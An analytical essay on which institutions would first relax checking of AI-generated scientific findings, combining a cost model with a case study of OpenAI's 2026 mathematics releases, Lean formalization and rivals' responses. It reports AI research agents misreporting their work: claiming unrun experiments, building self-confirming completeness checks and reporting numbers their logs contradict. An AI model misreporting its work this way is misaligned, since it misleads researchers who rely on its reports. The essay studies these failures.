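# Who Would First Stop Checking AI-Generated Science

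## What relaxing verification means and when it pays

AI systems now do much of the work behind some scientific papers. They propose hypotheses, write and run code, analyse data, prove theorems and draft the text. An AI-generated finding is a scientific claim whose central argument, prediction or analysis came from such a system. Verification is any check that is independent of that system and could show the finding to be wrong, such as an expert's review, a replication, a clinical trial or a formal proof check. Companies, universities, armies and governments all use scientific findings, and most check them first in some way. Those checking practices developed when findings arrived slowly. AI now produces findings faster than people can check them, which gives each institution a reason to check less, though the reason is much stronger for some than for others.

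The word "independent" matters in that definition because AI systems check their own work, often badly. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research papers. The researchers then read the working records for 64 of the papers. In 58, the agent had taken a narrow check as proof that the whole task was complete, or had accepted results that its own evidence contradicted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs done despite the omissions.

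### Why checking became the scarce step

Writing a plausible paper used to take a trained person a lot of time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this effort worked as a rough filter on unreliable work. AI has removed much of the effort of writing without comparably reducing the effort of checking. An author produces a paper once, but every reviewer or company that wants to rely on it has to reconstruct the argument from the prose, find the evidence for each claim, and recover assumptions the author never wrote down.

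*FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system that generated 166 papers on 67 topics. Under the accompanying review standard, reviewers should compare each manuscript with its code, experiment logs and raw output, and look for eight kinds of integrity failure, including invented references. Some of the papers went onto a public preprint server after "minimal human integrity review".

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the imbalance into a model with two cost curves. Every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

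cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

The first cost falls as computing power grows, but nothing comparable lowers the second. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because the expert who signs off stays responsible until the outcome is known. On that view, checking a new drug is expensive even if an expert needs only a few days to read the file, because harm from the drug could surface years later.

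Experience shortens the wait for an outcome, since an expert who has seen many cases can foresee how a new one will turn out. But people gain experience by doing routine work, which firms hand to AI first, so fewer juniors become seniors who could do the checking. As seniors grow scarce, their wages can rise faster than the speed at which they check.

In the model, a firm automates a task once doing so costs less than the human wage. It verifies the output only if that costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the authors call the "Runaway Risk Zone". More computing power moves tasks into the zone by making them cheaper to automate, and the loss of experience does so by making them more expensive to verify.

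Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will use output they cannot afford to check, rather than decline to use it, because each firm bears only a fraction of the damage its unverified output does. In their model, firms check less than a planner who counted all the damage would want whenever that fraction is below one, and they stop checking altogether as it falls to zero. Free-riding is part of the reason firms check too little, because one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its rivals get for free.

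This is theory, with no data behind the curves, and Catalini and colleagues describe their treatment of over-deployment as a sketch. The prediction also depends heavily on the assumption that human time limits verification. If AI systems could reliably check each other, the gap might close. Catalini and colleagues answer that a checker with the same training as the AI that did the work shares its blind spots. This is plausible, but they include it in the model as a penalty whose size they assume rather than measure.

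Mathematics is the clearest exception to the assumption. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Once a computer has checked a proof, people can trust it without following the argument, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem they had in mind. Translating an ordinary proof into such a language, which mathematicians call formalization, also takes work. Ma describes how projects split a long theorem into a graph of short claims so that many people, some of them not expert mathematicians, can each take a piece. The rest of science has no equivalent. Ma notes that a claim about a molecule or a plasma does not come with a formal statement to prove, so checking it takes evidence and judgment.

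### Three ways to relax, and five kinds of actor

Relaxing verification means using or releasing findings after less checking than the same actor or field required before. A field that has never replicated its results is therefore not relaxing verification when it continues to skip replication. An actor that relaxes verification while its rivals keep to the common standard is a defector. Three quite different acts fit the definition.

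Publishing unchecked means releasing a finding before anyone has verified it, whether or not the publisher discloses this. It takes the publisher little effort but leaves the checking to readers. A label such as "not yet verified" lowers the risk that readers are misled, but it doesn't reduce the checking they have to do.

Acting unchecked means spending money, building something or treating people based on an unverified finding. The actor risks its own resources or other people's health, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

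Changing the rule means that a regulator, journal or funder requires less verification from everyone. Only a body with authority over others can do this, and once it has, no individual actor counts as a defector. Rules can also tighten. Ma reports that in October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring peer review for survey articles before posting them, because AI had made papers without new results easy to write.

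There is little reason to expect the same actor to go first in all three. A group with nothing to sell may publish an unchecked result long before a manufacturer would build on it.

The actors differ mainly in what they can lose and in how much waiting harms them. A startup has limited money and time, and often has to show results before its next round of funding. An established company, or incumbent, has products, revenue and a reputation that a public failure would damage. A university laboratory competes for priority and grants. It mainly risks its standing among peers, while much of the harm from a wrong paper falls on the people who build on it. A military program measures its delays against an adversary's progress, and secrecy limits who can check its work. A state uses findings through its agencies, and it is the only one of the five that can change the rule for the others by law.

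### A rule for when skipping a check pays

Suppose an actor wants to use a finding. Let p be the probability that the finding is wrong, and L the total loss if someone relies on it when it is wrong. The actor bears only a share b of that loss. A check costs c to carry out, plus a delay cost d for the wait, and catches an error with probability q.

If the actor skips the check, it expects to lose p·b·L. If it checks, it pays c + d, and it still loses when the finding is wrong and the check misses the error, which adds p·(1 − q)·b·L. The check has therefore saved it p·q·b·L. Skipping pays when

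c + d > p·q·b·L

The share b plays the same role as the fraction of damage that each firm bears in Catalini and colleagues' model. It covers more than legal liability. For example, b is low for an actor whose error nobody would trace back to it, and for a manager who expects to leave before exposure, the public discovery that an unchecked finding was wrong.

The rule is a simplification. It assumes the actor is indifferent to risk and leaves out false alarms, in which a check rejects a true finding. It also assumes that an error caught in time leads to no further loss, which slightly overstates the value of checking, since a company that catches its error still has no product.

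The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose p·q is 10%, the total loss is $200 million and the check costs $1 million. Delay costs the startup and the incumbent $4 million each. The military program puts its cost of delay at $50 million because it fears that an adversary will get there first.

| Actor | Cost of checking (c + d) | Loss it would bear (b·L) | Expected saving from the check | Choice | p·q at which checking breaks even |
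|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $5m | $20m | $2m | skips | 25% |
| Incumbent | $5m | $200m | $20m | checks | 2.5% |
| Military program | $51m | $200m | $20m | skips | 25.5% |

The startup and the military program both skip the check, for unrelated reasons. The startup skips it because most of the loss would fall on others. That is a poor choice for society, since a check costing $5 million would have saved an expected $20 million, $18 million of it other people's. If a law made the startup liable for more of the damage, the startup would run the check once it stood to lose more than $50 million.

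Such a law wouldn't change the military program's decision, because the program already bears all the consequences. Its decision depends on how much it would lose by waiting, which it estimates itself, usually with no outsider able to audit the figure. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect a high estimate. In their model of geopolitical rivalry, each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses for safety while the other continues loses ground immediately, whereas the harm from a bad system comes later. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides take less care than either would like. This reasoning applies whether or not the rival is as close as the program believes.

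The last column of the table is the most useful for interpreting real cases. The startup and the military program would both skip checking until p·q passed about 1/4, whereas the incumbent should start checking when p·q reaches 1/40. An incumbent that skips checking has therefore either badly misjudged the odds or found a way to push the loss onto someone else.

### Actors that cannot pay for their mistakes

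Legal economists call the startup's position the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies the term to parties "unable to pay fully the amount for which they have been found legally liable". A firm with $20 million in assets loses $20 million whether the court awards $20 million or $200 million, so the law gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond the first $20 million. Even under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault, such a firm takes less care than it should.

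Parties whose assets fall short of the harm they could cause also engage in the risky activity too often (Shavell 2005). In science, a thinly funded company would check each AI-generated finding too little and build on too many such findings. Raising damages does nothing about either problem, because the company could not pay them. Requiring companies to hold minimum assets or carry liability insurance before they start can help, and Shavell's paper examines both requirements.

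Under certain conditions, a judgment-proof party takes too much precaution. If a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors would have taken the money it spent on care anyway, so the firm does not bear the full cost of that care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen in models where precaution makes an accident less likely, but never where it only makes the harm smaller. Verification mostly makes an accident less likely, by stopping wrong findings from going into use, so the exception could in principle apply to a startup. With the figures above, it changes little. The firm faces ruin in about one case in ten, so a $1 million check effectively costs it about $0.9 million, and waiting still costs $4 million.

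A rich firm can also benefit from another firm's limited assets. Economists who study liability have found large firms buying hazardous inputs from small suppliers with few assets to lose. An incumbent that would never skip a check in its own laboratory could buy a finding from a startup that had skipped it. Whether this protects the incumbent depends on the contract and on whether customers blame the brand they know.

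### How often AI-written research is defective

Nobody has measured p for AI-generated findings in general. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, a group centred on Carnegie Mellon University that worked with scientists from US national laboratories. Ten scientists supplied 15 research directions, in fields ranging from quantum computing and plasma physics to materials science. Each direction followed on from one of the scientist's own papers, and to the scientist's knowledge nobody had published work on it. Nine AI agents each received the original paper, its code and data, and a written list of conditions for a good follow-up. Each agent produced a follow-up paper, with code and logs, for every direction, making 135 submissions in total. The agents had no time limit and averaged about 14 hours per paper.

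None of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. That check asked whether a submission was trustworthy regardless of what it reported. Every number in the paper, for example, had to trace back to an entry in the logs. The most common defects were these, and many papers had several at once:

- a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions)
- reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85)
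- claims of completed work that the agent had not done (68)

Cruder offences were rare. Only two submissions presented results as computed when the agent had typed them directly into the code.

The count of 114 failures reflects a strict standard, since a single failed item was enough to fail a submission. But even when Lee and colleagues lowered the bar to 90% of the items, six of the nine agents still failed on every paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the full integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed it on none.

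The official judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same AI model that ranked first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions under the same rubric. It passed 12, whereas the official judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked the agents' makers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents cleanest, so favouritism does not obviously explain the ranking. The absolute failure rate is much less certain, and 114 is best read as one judge's count.

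Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 211 numerical results by hand and found 53 that the agents' own files did not support. In 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as if it were the error itself, and another reported a baseline score as the proposed method's. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way, so outright invention seems to be the smaller problem in this benchmark.

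A paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine may still have the right answer, and accurate records don't guarantee a correct finding. The failure rate of 114 out of 135 is therefore not an estimate of p, but it can still go into the rule as a rough bound on how much the choice of agent matters. If a check catches every defect, the incumbent in the example should check a paper by GPT-6 Astra, which failed on 4 of 15 papers, if even one defect in eleven overturns the finding. The startup should check it only if nearly all defects do. For the six agents that failed on every paper, the startup should also check if more than a quarter of defects overturn the finding. Fifteen papers per agent is a small sample, and the papers addressed open research problems in computational science, so the percentages should not be applied to drug discovery.

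In the same data, q varies more than a buyer of "verified" results might assume. The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each reported number, flagged only 3 of the 53 unsupported results. An AI verifier that also saw the surrounding context flagged 34. A stricter program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote withheld approval from 46, but also from about half of the sound results. An actor that ran only the file search could tell its customers that it had checked every figure, even though it had missed almost all of the unsupported results.

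### Why the first to move is likely to be wrong about the odds

With the evidence this loose, careful people will arrive at different values of p, and the differences do not cancel out when any actor can proceed alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this effect in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning actors each estimate, with some error, whether a step is worth taking, and the step happens as soon as any one of them decides in favour. Even if their average estimate is sound, the one who acts is the one with the most optimistic error, which here means the one who most underestimates p.

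This problem gets worse as the number of actors grows, even if none of them is reckless. If ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a check is unnecessary, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With twenty actors, it is 88%.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI-generated findings. Ten companies that use the same model and read the same accuracy figures from its developer will tend to make the same mistake. The chance that at least one of them errs then falls back towards 10%, but when one does, most of the others do too, and few sceptical rivals are left to notice. The curse also applies only when actors can act alone. Changing the rule usually takes a regulator or a journal, and a single body that decides for everyone can just as easily require too much checking as too little.

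Not every first mover suffers from the curse. The startup and the military program in the example skip the check even when they estimate p correctly, so their moving early is little evidence of whether the finding is sound. The incumbent would skip it only if it underestimated p by a factor of more than four. If an incumbent that bears its own losses is the first to stop checking, misjudgment is a more likely explanation than it would be for the other two, and rivals deciding whether to follow have less reason to take its move as evidence that the finding is sound.

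## OpenAI's mathematics releases of 2026 and how its rivals responded

OpenAI spent much of 2026 publishing mathematics produced by its AI systems, and the amount of checking varied widely between releases. A company can check a proof in Lean, sometimes within a day, whereas a trial of a new drug takes years. It therefore has less excuse for publishing a proof without that check than it would for publishing unchecked results in most other sciences.

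### From a withdrawn claim to 722 manuscripts

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder reported. Bloom's site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, which they could probably have avoided by asking Bloom first.

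OpenAI was more careful in the first half of 2026. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it presented attempts at all ten problems of a research-level challenge and cautioned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom himself co-wrote the paper that verified the disproof, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions.

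OpenAI raised the standard again at the start of August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covered long-standing problems in fields from sphere packing to the mathematics behind encryption. The model that found the arguments also translated each one into Lean, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. The accompanying files list twelve main results with the exact Lean statement of each. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, readers can check whether OpenAI proved the right theorems by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

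Lean cannot establish whether an idea is new or who had it first, and the August release had problems with both. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognized the central argument of the sphere-packing result from a 2016 paper of his own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Another result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, a claim it later corrected. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, and he blamed the publicity around it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve.

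The September result was far more prominent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, answered yes, with a written proof and a Lean formalization. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model then took 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalize the result in Lean.

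Later that month OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It gave no details at that point, so outsiders had nothing to check. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, and on 26 October it announced three more results.

| Date | What OpenAI announced | Lean proofs at release | What critics or OpenAI found later |
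|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 solved Erdős problems | none | The solutions already existed |
| August 2026 | 10 results | all | Missing credit to earlier papers |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, with a related result on the Euler equations | both | The Navier–Stokes Lean proof differs from the written one |
| Later in September | More than 100 solved problems | nothing released | – |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts | about 42% of main results | 3 withdrawn within a day, 14 revised |
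| 26 October | 3 results | Yang–Mills complete; no figure reported for the other two | Dispute over what the Yang–Mills theorem establishes |

Between early September and early October, OpenAI relaxed its standard from a Lean proof for every result to one for fewer than half.

### What OpenAI left unchecked in October

The 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, to which OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unverified ones could contain errors.

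The 42% figure comes from the repository. In Information Age (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, put the number of formalized main results at 300. The two figures agree if each manuscript has one main result, which leaves about 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction on which two derivative papers relied. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Infobae first credited OpenAI with catching the sign error, but a later Infobae article, drawing on Scientific American, credited outside experts, which would mean that they did checking OpenAI's own staff had skipped.

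At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, had defects. Others may have gone unnoticed, since reading the manuscripts was slow and hardly anyone had had time to do it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading expert on Lean, went through thirty in his own field. He found seven of interest and only one with a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

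Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve. The probability that a finding is wrong, p, depends partly on how many there were. Suppose the model cannot solve 3,700 of the 4,000 problems, but writes a convincing false proof for 2% of those. That would produce 74 false results alongside 300 true ones, so about a fifth of the published results would be wrong despite the low rate of false proofs. Lean would catch the false proofs among the formalized results, but not among the rest.

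### What a Lean check leaves open

People who have confirmed that a Lean file states the right theorem may still know little about the accompanying paper.

On the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguished two tasks that are both called formalization. In the easier one, an AI system receives a theorem and an alleged proof and must produce some Lean proof that the computer accepts. In the harder one, it must translate every definition and step faithfully. Success at the easier task shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is correct, because the system can change the argument.

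They demonstrated this with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this fact, which relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned valid code. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

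Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of a subtler kind in the Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in OpenAI's paper concerns an operation, written N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Undoing it can make a function rougher, so anyone who wants to control m derivatives of the output has to assume control of more than m derivatives of the input. The paper states that four extra are enough:

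size of N⁻¹F (up to m derivatives) ≤ constant × size of F (up to m + 4 derivatives)

The corresponding Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series from the one in the paper, which requires an additional derivative. The code therefore proves a weaker bound than the paper states. Elsewhere, an estimate for the fluid's pressure depends on one quantity in the paper and two in the code, and the arguments for it also differ.

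Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the work, thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). He and his colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore cite the theorem, but if they reuse the lemma with four extra derivatives, as they routinely do with such steps, they are relying on something the code doesn't verify. Buckmaster, an expert on these equations, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into them would provide new tools for understanding complicated fluid behaviour.

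Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in all cases. That result concerns mathematics in general, and people can still compare one paper with one set of code. When the team directed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, the model found the discrepancy in under four minutes. OpenAI could have run similar comparisons before publication at little cost, although people would still have had to check the model's findings.

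### Why OpenAI did not wait

Rivalry with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drove OpenAI's work in September. OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, Hindustan Times reported. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and learned that the rumour was wrong. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Fear of a rival's progress had raised OpenAI's delay cost, as it does for the military program in the earlier example, even though Anthropic had not made the progress OpenAI thought it had. Buckmaster also suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies.

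OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Lee suggests in Information Age that research-level mathematics would help the sale by supporting the idea that the company's models are approaching artificial general intelligence. This is her inference; OpenAI says its aim is to enable further progress in mathematics. OpenAI also needed open problems to test its models on, because they had become too good for its existing mathematics benchmarks, and the proofs were in part a by-product of those tests.

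Mathematicians also check the results and find errors at no cost to OpenAI. The guide to the October release, which summarized each result, ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. There is no evidence that the company planned to rely on unpaid checking, but the practice makes it cheaper for OpenAI to release a doubtful proof than to check it.

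These motives make OpenAI hard to classify, because it has an incumbent's products, revenue and reputation but also a startup's need to impress investors by a certain date. It sells access to its models, not theorems, so a false theorem gives its customers little reason to complain. Most of the loss falls on the mathematicians who spend weeks reading or building on it. In the rule from the previous section, OpenAI's share b of the total loss is very small, so skipping the check is in its interest at almost any value of p. The October release is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had good reason to trust the unformalized proofs.

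In August, OpenAI took responsibility for correctness, but in October it described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that they might contain errors. An error would therefore embarrass it less.

However, formalizing all the remaining results could have taken OpenAI weeks or months. A written proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but if nobody has yet put that theorem into Lean, whoever formalizes the proof has to prove the theorem from scratch. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran into this problem when it designed a benchmark around Lean proofs.

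### The case for publishing anyway

A release that is 42% formalized has had more mechanical checking than most of the mathematical literature, since mathematicians post preprints without Lean proofs every day. OpenAI labelled the results, promised to fix errors quickly and kept earlier versions public when it corrected a paper. The sign error was found within a day because the manuscripts were public. If OpenAI had withheld them, other people might have spent months on problems its model had already solved.

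Some mathematicians were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who produced the release's result on the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had.

Unlike many of OpenAI's manuscripts, an ordinary preprint normally has a human author who understands the argument and has checked it before posting. Lean was the obvious substitute for that check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. The company could have released those 300 on 6 October and added the others as their Lean proofs came in, with little disadvantage to itself. Its defence is a good argument for publishing, but it does not explain why OpenAI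 published the checked and unchecked results together.

### How mathematicians responded

The strongest protest came before the drop in formal checking. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to Infobae, more than 8,000 signatures were gathered for a joint statement that accused OpenAI of rushing, without time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

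The mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but objected that the 166-page manuscript taught them very little. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who signed the medalists' statement, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript. The protest is weak evidence of how mathematicians punish unchecked findings, because the theorem that provoked it came with a Lean proof.

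OpenAI responded by setting up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Martin Hairer, who had signed the medalists' statement, joined the panel. OpenAI said from the start that the group would have no say over the pace of the company's internal work.

AGMAI gathered more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. It recommended that a paper that some mathematician fully understands should go through the usual preprint, peer review and talks. It made separate recommendations for papers that nobody yet understands, and OpenAI said a week later that it had drawn on them.

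| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Refused |
| Deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Formalize as far as possible and state the status of the rest | About 42% formalized, with a warning about the rest |
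| For each result, disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Model unnamed; ten summaries of reasoning; an average computing cost |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how the company chose them | Total of about 4,000 given, but no list of failures |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs, without dates |

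OpenAI openly rejected the first of these, arguing in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to build tools for scientists. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and they suspected that the model had set its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

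OpenAI can claim to have largely followed AGMAI's advice on formal checking. AGMAI, the profession's own advisory group, wanted results released as soon as possible. Where formalization would cause unacceptable delays, it accepted unformalized proofs if their status was clearly stated. After the release, the group described publication as the start of a process and said that people still needed time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

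The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI, Infobae reported. Less than three weeks later, five prominent physicists were assessing a proof for the company, so the call did not cut OpenAI off from expert help.

A meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard on 22 and 23 October recommended continued partnerships with AI companies. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), formal proof should supplement existing practice, and authors should still understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for all claims, including those a computer has checked.

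The report also urges mathematicians to stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially where AI can supply the argument with little work. This proposal could do more than the call for a boycott, because mathematicians would lose less credit if they waited for a check and came second. It would have less effect on OpenAI, which also has investors and customers to impress.

### The proof that OpenAI held back

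On 26 October OpenAI released the model's output for two results: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. A third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. Another Millennium problem is to prove that this theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists examined it.

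The model had written its proof by 9 September. OpenAI said in its announcement, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that it had postponed release until the Lean version was complete because the work was so long and complex. The Lean version took until 16 October. OpenAI thus waited 37 days for a check on this proof, and during the same weeks it released about 420 manuscripts without one. A likely explanation is that OpenAI had more to lose from an error in a proof of a Millennium problem, which would make headlines, than from one in an obscure paper.

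More checking didn't satisfy the critics, because OpenAI had announced the result without letting outsiders test it. AGMAI called for immediate release. On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, and published about a million lines of it. They withheld the written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. By 26 November they had released the manuscript too, citing the controversy over their decision, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

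The remaining dispute, which Lean cannot settle, is whether a correct theorem answers the problem that mathematicians posed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official description of the problem rules out "weak existence", a proof that some limiting theory exists without a proof of its key properties. He argues that OpenAI has shown only that. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone", and the five physicists judged that it had satisfied the existence part. Their expertise counts for a lot, but Witten's praise does not answer Woit's objection.

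### What Anthropic, Google and Meta did

On 20 November Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He posted a four-page note and the complete proof in Lean, but no human-readable proof. In the note, he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

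Independent confirmation took one day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that neither Alpöge nor Claude had written. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and separate proof checkers validated the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organizations that support Lean and its library, certified the statement and the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

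Anthropic was under the same kind of pressure as OpenAI. It went public in the week of the announcement, and the two companies were competing over the same famous problems. Its employee nevertheless released a result that outsiders could verify completely, so going public does not by itself lead to less checking. The comparison with OpenAI's October release is imperfect, because one theorem is easier to formalize than several hundred, and a mistake about the Riemann hypothesis would have been humiliating. Alpöge was also not always so strict. Woit wrote in October that Alpöge and a collaborator, Ethan Sussman, were also claiming a Yang–Mills proof that ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

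Google's position is harder to judge. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists it among the companies that have reported AI-driven advances in mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of its DeepMind laboratory, called OpenAI's withdrawn claim of October 2025 "embarrassing", which suggests that he saw some advantage in looking more careful. DeepMind has also published a large collection of open problems stated in Lean, which makes anyone's claim easier to verify, as Mathlib's statement did for the Riemann hypothesis. None of this shows how thoroughly Google checks its own results before announcing them.

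Meta took a more traditional approach. A few days before OpenAI's October release, it said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians used the ordinary chat window, so other researchers could try the same tool. Named mathematicians took responsibility for each paper, which is close to what AGMAI recommends for work that somebody understands.

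Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have made a comparable mass release of unformalized proofs. The most prominent rival result met a higher standard of correctness than OpenAI's October release, and OpenAI waited for Lean verification before announcing its Yang–Mills proof. Lean made it possible to compete on correctness by giving a careful company an easy way to prove that it had been careful. But readability declined. OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes paper that experts struggled to learn from, and ten weeks later Alpöge published 17 million lines of code with no paper.

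## Startups that sell AI-made discoveries

Some startups that use AI for science have published claims that were discredited within days, while others sell little besides checking. The second group doesn't fit the common expectation that startups would stop checking first because they are short of time and limited liability caps what they can lose.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-up

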